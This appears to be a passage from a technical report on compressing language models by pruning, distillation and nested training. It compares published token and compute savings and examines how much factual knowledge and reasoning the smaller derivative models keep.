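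Both teams report that every nested model matched or outperformed separately trained models of comparable size. Their main comparisons cover mathematics, science, programming and, in Star Elastic, instruction following. MMLU-Pro is the only broad test of knowledge among them. These results support nested training as a way to make competitive reasoning models, but they don't establish how much of the parent's factual knowledge the smaller models keep, because a small model can match others of its size while retaining much less knowledge than its parent has.

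Nesting also lets a program switch model sizes partway through an answer. In Star Elastic, the best arrangement used a smaller model for the long reasoning and a larger one for the final answer. Compared with using one model throughout, this gave up to 16 percent higher accuracy and responses up to 1.9 times as fast.

Nested training suits a developer who wants several related sizes, particularly if they have to share one device's memory. Nvidia estimates that it takes about a seventh of the tokens of earlier compression methods and claims a 360-fold saving over pretraining, but both figures are for a whole family. For a single derivative, ordinary pruning and distillation are simpler, and all the training goes into that one model. A cascade gives each size its own weights, so improving one can't damage another.

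Nested training also changes the full-size model. The 12-billion-parameter version in the Nemotron Elastic file has the same shape as the original Nemotron Nano V2 but different weights, so test results for the original don't automatically apply to it.

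## Counting how many training tokens are saved

Published estimates of the saving in training tokens range from about 5-fold to 360-fold, mostly because they make different comparisons. A meaningful ratio compares two models of the same size with the same scores, one derived from a larger model and one trained from scratch. Most published ratios instead compare models that differ in size, quality or training data.

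### What the published figures compare

| Derivative | Retraining tokens | Comparison model | Its tokens | Token ratio | Derivative's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 50 billion | OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 20 | Slightly higher |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8 trillion | 40 | Higher |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4.5B | 94 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 160 | Lower |
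| MN-Minitron 8.4B | 380 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 40 | Higher |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1 to 3 trillion | Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 12 to 36 | About equal |
| Nemotron Elastic 6B and 9B | 110 billion | None (an estimate) | 40 trillion | 360 | No comparison |

Sheared-LLaMA comes closest to comparing token counts at equal quality. Xia and colleagues found that their 2.7B model matched OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 after about 31 billion tokens, 1/32 of that model's training budget, and they base their claim that pruning needs only 3 percent of the compute on this result. After its full 50 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 56.7 percent on 11 tests, compared with 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. The two models were trained on different data, but an earlier OpenLLaMA, trained on a trillion tokens from the same RedPajama dataset as the pruned model, averaged only 55.1.

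In a smaller experiment, Xia and colleagues also used the same data for the parent, derivative and comparison models. They pruned a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a research family with public training data, to 160 million parameters. After training on 10 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 43.5 percent, the same as the original Pythia-160M after 300 billion. That is a 30-fold saving in tokens for the same average score, but they call the results very preliminary, and models this small may behave differently from those people actually use.

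Minitron 8B outscored Nemotron-3 8B on eight of nine tests, with 63.8 percent against 54.7 on MMLU, so the token saving at equal quality might exceed 40-fold. But Nemotron-3 was Nvidia's previous generation, and some of the gap may come from better training data. MN-Minitron beat Llama 3.1 8B on all nine tests, but that comparison has a similar weakness because MN-Minitron was derived from Mistral NeMo, which is unrelated to Llama.

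The 160-fold figure for Llama-3.1-Minitron is the least informative of the figures that use a real comparison model. Sreenivas and colleagues, who round it to 150, divided the tokens used for the 8B parent by the tokens used for Minitron, which is smaller and scores lower. They didn't train a 4.5B model from scratch for comparison.

*Ministral 3* compares its 1 to 3 trillion training tokens with 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, but of those two it gives test scores only for Qwen3. It reports that its 8-billion-parameter model scores within a point of the Qwen3 model of that size on three broad exams, and 4 to 5 points higher on TriviaQA and competition mathematics. The two models are fairly well matched, but the paper doesn't say how many tokens each Ministral 3 size was trained on.

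The 360-fold figure is an estimate, because Nvidia never trained the 6B and 9B models from scratch. Taghibakhshi and colleagues assumed that each would take 20 trillion tokens, based on the 12B parent, and divided the total by the 110 billion used for their nested family. Their claim of a seven-fold saving over earlier compression methods is also partly an estimate. It compares 110 billion tokens with 750 billion, of which 480 billion went on trial runs to find good model shapes and 270 billion on the final training.

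Developers seldom include such trial runs in their headline figures. Muralidharan and colleagues tried 15 shapes for Minitron 8B, at about 1.8 billion tokens each. That adds 27 billion tokens to the 94 billion they report.

### Whether to count the parent

Muralidharan and colleagues report a 40-fold saving for each derivative but only a 1.8-fold saving for the whole family of 15B, 8B and 4B models. The parent accounts for the difference, because Nvidia still had to train it in full. In units of 10¹⁷ operations, one training step costs 4.4 for the 15B model, 2.5 for the 8B and 1.2 for the 4B. If every model takes the same number of steps from scratch, and each derivative takes a fortieth as many, the saving is:

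(4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2) / (4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40) = 8.1 / 4.49 = 1.8

Parameter counts alone give the same answer: (15 + 8 + 4) / 15 = 1.8. Even if training the derivatives took no compute, the saving would rise only to 8.1 / 4.4, or 1.84, so reducing the retraining compute could hardly improve it, but deriving more models from the same parent would. The calculation leaves out the compute for running the teacher during distillation, which would lower the saving to about 1.77.

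Anyone who starts from another company's released model does not have to train the parent model. For the two small models alone, the saving is 40-fold by Nvidia's count, or about 22-fold if the teacher's forward passes are included.

Xia and colleagues suggest that pruning may be more efficient even when the parent's training is counted. Their 1.3B derivative averaged 51.0 percent after training on 50 billion tokens, in addition to the 2 trillion used to train its parent. TinyLlama 1.1B averaged 50.0 percent after training on 3 trillion. But each token takes about six times as much compute to process in the 7B parent as in TinyLlama, so training the parent took about 8 × 10²² operations and training TinyLlama about 2 × 10²². On this evidence, pruning saves tokens overall but saves compute only if the parent has other uses.

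### From tokens to compute

Distillation makes each token more expensive, and teacher correction adds a training run of its own. For Llama-3.1-Minitron, the usual rule gives:

Distillation: (6 × 4.5 billion + 2 × 8 billion) × 94 billion = 4.0 × 10²¹

Teacher correction: 6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10²¹

Training from scratch: 6 × 4.5 billion × 15 trillion = 4.1 × 10²³

| Costs included | Operations | Saving |
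|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 160-fold |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 100-fold |
| All of the above and teacher correction | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 46-fold |

If Nvidia's two Llama derivatives shared one corrected teacher, half the tokens used for the correction count toward each model, and the saving is about 63-fold. Correcting the teacher during distillation worked about as well and would make the saving about 57-fold for a single model.

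The same conversion reduces the other ratios:

| Derivative | Token ratio | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | 40 | 25 |
| MN-Minitron 8.4B | 40 | 20 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12 to 36 | 6 to 18 |
| Nemotron Elastic 6B and 9B | 360 | About 200 |

The figure for MN-Minitron includes teacher correction. Counting the teacher's compute halves Ministral's ratio, because running the 24B teacher takes as much compute as training the 8B student. For the 3B model, running the teacher takes more than twice as much compute as training the student. Sheared-LLaMA had no teacher, so its compute ratio is almost the same as its token ratio.

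Even the 46-fold figure assumes that a 4.5B model would need 15 trillion tokens to match the derivative, and it might need far fewer. Muralidharan and colleagues list several small models with MMLU scores not far below the derivative's 60.5 percent. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-2, has 2.7 billion parameters and scored 57.5 percent after 1.4 trillion tokens. If 3 trillion tokens were enough for a 4.5B model, the saving would be only about 9-fold. The number of tokens assumed for training from scratch therefore affects the result more than the compute needed to run or correct the teacher, and the only way to find that number is to train the same model from scratch.

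### Pruned weights against random weights

Before large language models existed, researchers had already asked whether the weights that remain after pruning are worth inheriting. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this on image classifiers in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. With structured pruning, a network of the pruned shape did at least as well when they trained it from random weights as when it inherited its weights. This suggested that pruning was useful for finding a good shape and the inherited weights added little. When they removed scattered individual weights instead, training from scratch fell short on larger tasks.

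Two members of that team, Zhuang Liu and Mingjie Sun, returned to the question in June 2026 with Xu and colleagues. They trained a parent with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web text. They pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens from the same collection. For each pruned shape, they also trained two models from random weights:

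- One had the same 50 billion tokens as the retraining, to test whether pruned weights are a better starting point.
- The other had all 250 billion tokens, including those used for the parent, to test whether more data makes up for the lack of a parent.

They chose the learning rate for each run by testing five values in short trials. They averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests of common sense, reading and school science. Besides four structured methods, they tested two unstructured ones, Wanda and SparseGPT, which set half of the individual weights to zero. In the "2:4" versions, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can run faster.

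| Method | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

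With the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned model beat its counterpart trained from scratch by 4 to 9 points. Pruned weights are a better starting point than random ones, even with structured pruning, so the result for image classifiers doesn't hold here.

The comparison at 250 billion tokens is much closer. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can match or overtake structured pruning, while unstructured pruning keeps an advantage. The results support this only loosely, because two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared-LLaMA, finished ahead of training from scratch, although most of FLAP's lead comes from BoolQ, a single test of yes-or-no questions. Xu and colleagues also advise against generalizing the advantage of unstructured pruning.

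Most of these gaps are also small enough to be noise. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.6. Variation between training runs adds to this and may be large. The width-pruned model had better perplexity and higher accuracy after 30 billion retraining tokens than after 50 billion, and its accuracy at 30 billion (69.4) was higher than that of the model trained from scratch on 250 billion. The 50-billion-token run may have gone badly. If so, the evidence that training from scratch overtakes width pruning is weak.

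The unstructured models also had an easier comparison, because their counterparts were trained from scratch with the same half of their weights fixed at zero, which other researchers have found difficult. A developer who wanted a model of that size would train an ordinary dense one. The dense model with the Minitron width shape scored 67.5 after 250 billion tokens, the same as the unstructured SparseGPT model and 0.6 below the best Wanda model.

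Here too, the two approaches used the same number of tokens but different amounts of compute. Training the 8B parent and retraining the derivative took about 1.1 × 10²² operations, compared with 6.8 × 10²¹ for training the 4.5B model from scratch on 250 billion tokens. With the same compute, the model from scratch could have been trained on about 400 billion tokens. Training from scratch looks like the better choice for a laboratory that needs one small model and has no parent.

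### How many tokens the inherited weights are worth

Xu and colleagues also studied the case of a laboratory that downloads its parent model rather than training it. They pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the result on 10 billion to 500 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy for the width-pruned model. The last column shows how far the depth-pruned model leads a model of the same shape trained from scratch.

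| Tokens | From scratch | Width-pruned Llama | Lead with width pruning | Lead with depth pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 46.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| 30 billion | 55.5 | 68.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| 50 billion | 59.0 | 70.1 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 250 billion | 67.4 | 71.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 500 billion | 68.5 | 72.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

(These figures come from a breakdown that differs by up to 0.9 points from the previous table for the same runs.)

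The width-pruned Llama reached an average accuracy of 68.6 percent after 30 billion training tokens, while a model of the same size trained from scratch needed 500 billion to reach 68.5 percent. That is about a 17-fold saving. No teacher was involved, so the saving applies to compute as well as tokens. The eight individual scores actually average 68.4 and 67.6 percent, respectively, rather than the printed figures, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher.

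Other measures give different ratios:

- On C4 web text, the pruned model's perplexity after 10 billion tokens (14.40) matched that of the model from scratch after 250 billion (14.37), a 25-fold saving.
- On held-out DCLM text, the pruned model's loss after 30 billion tokens (2.47) matched that of the model from scratch after 250 billion (2.46), an 8-fold saving.

The DCLM comparison probably favours the model trained from scratch, because it was trained only on DCLM text, while the pruned model inherited weights that Meta had trained on a different mixture. A saving of 8- to 25-fold seems a reasonable estimate for width pruning at this size.

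Depth pruning saved fewer tokens. The depth-pruned model had a loss of 2.50 on DCLM after 50 billion tokens, and the model trained from scratch reached 2.49 after 250 billion, a saving of about 5-fold. The saving was smaller when measured by accuracy, because the depth-pruned model scored lower than the model trained from scratch at those token counts. Sheared-LLaMA averaged 67.0 after 50 billion tokens, the same as its counterpart trained from scratch on 500 billion, a 10-fold saving.

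The lead shrinks as both models train for longer, but the token saving could remain because each additional point also takes more tokens. Doubling the data from 250 to 500 billion tokens raised the score of the model trained from scratch by only 1.1 points, so closing the remaining gap of 3.6 points could take a very large number of tokens. None of the runs was long enough to show when, or whether, training from scratch would reach 72.1. The 17-fold figure therefore applies to one fairly modest level of quality, and we can't extend it to models trained on trillions of tokens.

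Xia and colleagues offer a thought experiment about how much training a pruned model inherits, assuming that training is spread evenly over a model's parameters. Llama 2 7B trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 285 per parameter, so a 1.3B model pruned from it would inherit the equivalent of 0.37 trillion tokens. A 1.3B model pruned from a 13B model trained on the same data would inherit only 0.2 trillion, which suggests that a larger parent isn't necessarily better. Xia and colleagues stress that this estimate is rough. For Llama 3.1, it implies that keeping 4.5 of 8 billion parameters would preserve the equivalent of about 8.4 trillion tokens, but in the experiment, pruned weights and 30 billion tokens of retraining together did only about as well as 500 billion tokens from scratch.

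Training the parent on more tokens improves the pruned model less than the difference in token counts suggests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 75 times as many tokens as Xu and colleagues used for their parent. After 500 billion retraining tokens, the width-pruned version of Llama scored 72.1, compared with 69.6 for the width-pruned version of Xu and colleagues' model. With depth pruning, the scores were 69.2 and 68.1. But the tests mostly cover common sense and school science, and a better-trained parent might make more difference on specialised subjects.

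The study also left out distillation, which Nvidia and Mistral both use. For a 4.5B student with an 8B teacher, distillation raises the compute per token by about 59 percent, so it saves compute overall only if it cuts the number of tokens needed by more than 37 percent. In the Nemotron experiments described earlier, it fell just short of that on HellaSwag, cutting tokens by about a third, but it raised MMLU scores substantially. Xu and colleagues did not use MMLU, so their savings probably understate what distillation can achieve on tests of academic knowledge.

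In the Nemotron experiments, the model trained from scratch still scored lower on MMLU than the distilled one, even with four times as many tokens. Distillation therefore saved at least 4-fold in tokens and, counting the teacher's forward passes, at least 1.8-fold in compute. The savings at equal MMLU scores could be much higher, but measuring them would require a longer run from scratch.

### How the saving changes with deeper pruning

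Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 billion tokens at higher pruning ratios, using the parent model they had trained themselves. The table lists their nominal pruning ratios and gives the leads in points of average accuracy.

| Pruning ratio | Parameters left | Lead with depth pruning | Lead with width pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 billion | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 62.5% | About 3 billion | 1.2 | 8.0 |
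| 75% | About 2 billion | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 81.3% | 1.5 billion | −0.2 | 5.1 |

They conclude that pruning's advantage shrinks as the ratio rises and nearly vanishes at the highest ratio. This is true of depth pruning, but width pruning still led by 5.1 points at a ratio of 81.3 percent, and its advantage in perplexity on WikiText-2 grew from 2.2 to 4.4.

The shape of the depth-pruned models helps explain the difference. At the highest ratio, the model has only 2 of the 32 layers left, and its token embedding tables hold about 70 percent of its parameters, so it keeps very little of the parent's processing. The width-pruned model of the same size keeps all 32 layers in a narrower form.

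These results compare the two starting points at a fixed budget and don't show how many tokens each ratio saves. A developer who needs a very small model can also prune in stages, as Nvidia and Mistral did. Xu and colleagues didn't test this approach.

### What scaling laws add

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and its number of training tokens. In *P² Law*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted one for pruned models, which uses the parent's size and loss, the pruning ratio and the number of retraining tokens to predict the loss after retraining. It implies that once a developer has retrained on a substantial amount of text, adding more lowers the loss only a little. The average for Llama's width-pruned derivative followed this pattern, rising by 3.8 points between 10 and 50 billion tokens but by only 2.0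 points between 50 and 500 billion.

Such a law can help a developer decide when to stop retraining. To calculate how many tokens are saved, the developer would also need a law that predicts the loss of a model trained from scratch on the same data, and would have to find the token count at which the two predicted losses are equal.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when it helps to train a student model with a teacher. Their students started from random weights, so the results cover distillation without pruning. If a suitable teacher already exists, or will be used for many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of compute.

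This agrees with the 1.8-fold saving for the Nemotron family and with Xu and colleagues' comparison at equal total tokens. In all three cases, the large savings depend on already having a trained parent or teacher. The limit on compute also suggests that very long distillation runs, such as those using trillions of tokens, may gain little from the teacher. However, pruned students start much closer to the teacher than randomly initialized ones, so the limit could differ for them.

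### Starting from an existing small model

Instead of pruning a large model or training a small one from scratch, a developer can download a small model and train it further. Xia and colleagues tried this with INCITE-Base-3B, an open model that had already been trained on 800 billion tokens. It began well ahead of the freshly pruned Llama 2 but soon stopped improving, and the pruned model, Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, overtook it. Pythia-160M gave a similar result. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have used the best learning rate for INCITE, which would have made pruning look better than it should.

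They also expect pruning to have a larger advantage when the parent is much better than the available small model. If the small model is already competitive with the parent, it may be the better starting point. This is realistic now that companies release small models, such as Qwen3, trained on tens of trillions of tokens. A developer who wants a general-purpose model should therefore test released models of the right size before pruning a larger one.

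## Measuring which knowledge and skills survive

A pruned model can lose facts while keeping its ability to reason, or the reverse, and an average over many tests hides the difference. The most direct tests of factual recall are open questions that a model has to answer without looking anything up, such as the quiz questions in TriviaQA and the search-engine queries in Natural Questions. Mathematics and programming tests mainly measure skill. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU fall in between, because a model can sometimes recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or rule out the wrong ones.

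Reasoning can also improve factual recall slightly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning on obscure factual questions. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, though 12 models did no better. A derivative that reasons poorly may therefore fail to retrieve some facts it still stores.

### Facts and skills in the Ministral 3 family

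*Ministral 3* allows an unusually direct comparison because Mistral derived three model sizes from one 24-billion-parameter parent by the same procedure. The last column shows the relative change between the largest and smallest of the three.

| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B | Change, 14B to 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | −21% |
| Natural Questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | −27% |
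| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | −11% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | −11% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | −12% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 | −15% |

Factual recall fell at every step from 24B to 3B, with the TriviaQA score dropping about 6.7 points per halving in size. The smallest model kept 75 percent of the parent's TriviaQA score and 64 percent of its Natural Questions score, but it did better than the parent at mathematics. Its lower GPQA Diamond score means little, since the difference is only six of the test's 198 questions.

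Pruning can't have raised the mathematics scores, so the retraining must have. The whole gain appears in the 14B model, which scored 11.8 points above its parent, and the smaller models scored progressively lower. The retraining data mix, which *Ministral 3* doesn't describe in detail, may have contained more mathematics than the parent's. The teacher may also have helped, because Mistral found that post-trained teachers improve mathematics but not recall, and the paper lists this finding among those that influenced the design. To separate these causes from the effect of pruning, Mistral would have had to continue training the full 24B model on the same text with the same teacher.

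Nvidia's derivative of Mistral NeMo 12B comes closer to such a control, because Nvidia also trained the parent briefly on the retraining text. Sreenivas and colleagues report that the 8.4B derivative beat the original parent on GSM8K (58.5 against 56.4) and HumanEval (36.2 against 23.8). The briefly retrained parent did not improve on either benchmark, but it gained 5.3 points on MBPP and scored higher there than the derivative. It had much less training on the new text than the derivative did, so that text could still explain most of the derivative's gains.

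Because the three Ministral derivatives had similar retraining, the last column of the table is a fairer guide to the effect of size. Both skills and recall declined from 14B to 3B, but scores on the two tests of open recall fell by about twice as large a percentage as scores in mathematics and programming.

### The size-predicted score

A 3B model is expected to know less than the 24B model it was derived from. To find out whether it knows more than other small models, testers need a size-predicted score, which is the score expected of a model of the same size and period trained from scratch. They can estimate it by testing several such models, or by fitting a curve through the scores of many models and reading off the value at the derivative's size.

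Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, fitted a curve of this kind in two steps. They first trained small reference models to relate the loss on test answers to the number of parameters N and training tokens D, then related that loss to the test score S:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

The other letters are fitted constants. With D fixed at 1 trillion tokens, the two equations give an expected score for a reference model of any size. Xiao and colleagues mostly use them to find the size at which a reference model would match a given model's score. They divide this effective size by the given model's actual size and call the result density. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 1.5.

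The "densing law" is the finding that the highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. The same paper compared several compressed models with their larger relatives. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B all had a lower density than Llama 3.1 8B, the model they came from. The only exception was Gemma 2 9B, which learned from a larger teacher but inherited none of its weights.

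A derivative can be less dense than its parent and still score above what its size predicts. For example, if an 8B parent has a density of 2 and its 4B derivative has a density of 1.5, the derivative still performs like a 6B reference model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the compressed models had too little training. That could be true of Nvidia's model, which was retrained on 94 billion tokens, but it is a weak explanation for the Llama 3.2 models, which Meta retrained on up to 9 trillion.

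Density is also a poor measure of factual knowledge. Four of the five tests behind it cover reasoning, mathematics and programming, and the fifth is MMLU. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters and at most about 50 billion training tokens, so the fitted curve must be extrapolated far to cover the models of interest.

#### A curve for facts alone

Li built a test of 1,400 factual questions whose answers can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as the year a particular museum opened. The questions range from ones that a 0.5-billion-parameter model answers correctly to ones that nearly every model gets wrong. After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li scored 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size alone explained 91 percent of the variance in their scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 points.

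Derivation changes size by much less than tenfold. Between Llama 3.1 8B and its 4.5B derivative, the expected difference is:

15.9 × log₁₀(8.03 / 4.51) = 4.0 points

Individual models scatter widely around the line. A size estimated from a score can be too high or too low by a factor of 3.2 (a 90 percent interval), or about 8 points. If the parent were exactly on the line and the derivative kept every fact, the derivative would score only 4 points above the prediction for its size, well within the normal scatter. For a cut from 24B to 3B, the difference would be 14.4 points, which exceeds that scatter, so full retention would be detectable. Li's line is therefore too imprecise to detect inherited knowledge after light pruning, and a test would need closely matched comparison models.

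The parent may also be unusual. Llama 3.3 70B scores nine or ten points above the line on this test, roughly what the line predicts for a model four times its size. If Nvidia's 49B derivative lost only the 2.5 points that its smaller size predicts, it would stay equally far above the line. Its high score would then come from its parent's strength, and pruning would have preserved no more than the usual share.

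For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters. Removing experts should therefore reduce factual knowledge somewhat, even if each token still uses the same number of parameters. As expected, Nvidia's 88B derivative of gpt-oss-120B scored slightly lower than its parent on all three knowledge-heavy tests.

#### Why the period matters

Scores on some tests have risen over time among models of the same size, and Li measured how fast.

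| Test | Models | Variance explained by size | Rise per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

On Li's own test, the change over time was indistinguishable from zero, so a tester can compare a derivative's factual recall with that of older models. On GPQA Diamond, however, a one-year difference in model age corresponds to about 24 points.

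Nvidia's MN-Minitron 8.4B scored 69.5 on MMLU, 5.4 points more than Mistral 7B, which came out 11 months earlier. At 0.58 points a month, the passage of time alone would account for a rise of 6.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.3, is the better comparison because it came out only a month before MN-Minitron.

### Derivatives against models of similar size

Mistral tested its derivatives alongside Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 with a single evaluation procedure.

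| Model | TriviaQA | MATH | MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8 | 48.7 | 76.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.9 | 67.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 70.3 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 68.1 | 62.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 63.9 | 57.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0 | 29.4 | 62.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 59.2 | 60.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53.0 | 40.5 | 75.9 |

The derivatives recall more trivia than the Qwen models and less than the Gemma models. Ministral 3 3B scores 6.2 points higher than the larger Qwen 3 4B and 4.8 points lower than Gemma 3 4B. Because the two 4B models are 11 points apart, size alone doesn't predict a trivia score. Whether pruning seems to preserve more or fewer facts than expected for a model's size therefore depends on which family is used for comparison.

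The ranking nearly reverses on MMLU-Redux. Gemma 3 4B matches Qwen 3 8B on trivia but scores 17 points lower on this exam. A high exam score is evidently weak evidence of broad factual recall, even among unpruned models.

Sheared-LLaMA gives a more negative result for facts. Its 2.7B derivative beat both versions of OpenLLaMA-3B on average but scored 16.5 on Natural Questions, compared with 18.6 for the first version and 17.1 for the second. The gap to the second version could be noise. The derivative's largest lead was on HellaSwag, where it scored 70.8 against 62.6 and 67.6. The 1.3B derivative scored 9.6 on Natural Questions, behind TinyLlama's 12.1 but ahead of Pythia-1.4B's 6.2.

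The parent, Llama 2 7B, scored 28.8 on Natural Questions, a figure that the paper's table appears to have swapped with the one for a neighbouring test. The 2.7B model kept 57 percent of the parent's score, and the 1.3B model kept a third. Neither result suggests that a small derivative keeps most of its parent's factual knowledge.

Minitron's results look stronger because they rely on MMLU. The width-pruned 4.5B model scored 60.5, close to the 64.0 of Gemma 7B, which has almost twice as many parameters. But in KT's experiment, distillation raised the MMLU score without improving recall on Natural Questions, so MMLU can be misleading. Testing Nvidia's Llama derivatives and several models of similar size on TriviaQA or Natural Questions would show whether their MMLU scores reflect recall.

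### Evidence that knowledge survives better than reasoning

*UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested seven compression methods and found that factual knowledge largely survives while reasoning suffers. Nvidia's depth-pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B kept 92 percent of the parent's performance on knowledge tests but only 47 percent on reasoning tests. The width-pruned version kept 95 percent on knowledge and 61 percent on reasoning.

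Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The knowledge score averages five multiple-choice tests, and two of them, HellaSwag and PIQA, measure common sense more than stored facts. None of the five requires the model to produce a fact unaided. Two of the three reasoning tests require a written solution, so the comparison partly measures the difference between choosing an answer and writing one. Ministral 3's knowledge scores show a similar pattern after a comparable cut. The 14B model has 42 percent fewer parameters than its parent and kept 98 percent of the parent's score on MMLU, 94 percent on TriviaQA and 87 percent on Natural Questions.

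Von Rad and colleagues also overstate how much badly damaged models retain, because they divide the compressed model's score by the parent's without subtracting the score expected from guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4 and one version with half its individual weights set to zero scored 27.6. By their calculation, that version kept 45 percent of the parent's performance, but subtracting 25 from both scores reduces the figure to 7 percent. The correction matters less for Nvidia's derivatives, whose MMLU scores of 60.9 and 58.0 are close to the parent's.

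The reasoning losses are probably overstated. The parent scored 76.8 on GSM8K, which is typical of the post-trained Llama and far above the 48.6 that Nvidia measured for the base version. The derivatives scored 30.0 and 51.6, far below the 71.1 and 79.8 that Nvidia reports for its own post-trained versions. The comparison seems to be between a post-trained parent and derivatives that had no post-training, which would explain much of the apparent loss.

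These results are compatible with Mistral's. Light pruning leaves most multiple-choice knowledge intact but can seriously harm reasoning, though further training partly restores it. Deeper pruning reduces open recall, and additional training on mathematics does not restore the missing facts.

### How many facts a small model can hold

A model with fewer parameters has less room for facts. Judging whether this prevents a small derivative from knowing much more than any other small model requires an estimate of how much a parameter can store.

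Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models store by training them on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and the other four attributes take another 31 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1. The models could use these facts to answer questions without repeating the original sentence.

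Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and estimated a memorisation capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. A later random-data experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8. The estimate clearly depends on the set-up, so a range is safer to use than a single figure.

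| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5B derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 6.4 billion bits | 3.6 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16.1 billion | 9.0 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 28.9 billion | 16.2 billion |

At 2 bits per parameter, the derivative can store the attributes of about 190 million of the invented people. If the parent had filled its 16.1 billion bits, the derivative would lose at least 7 billion of them. If the parent had used only half its capacity, the derivative could in principle keep everything.

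Small models trained on little text don't come near the limit of how much knowledge they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits a word. The shortest from-scratch training run by Xu and colleagues used 10 billion tokens, perhaps 7.5 billion words. Even if that text contained as much knowledge per word and never repeated itself, it would hold only about 5 billion bits, less than the 9 billion that a 4.5B model can store. In practice the model would learn far less, because most facts would appear only a few times in the text.

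A derivative can therefore store much more knowledge than a lightly trained model of its own size without exceeding any limit. The retraining text probably supplies little of this knowledge. A fact that appears once in every billion tokens would appear about 94 times in Nvidia's retraining run and 15,000 times in Meta's original training. If the derivative recalls such a fact well, it most likely inherited it from the original model.

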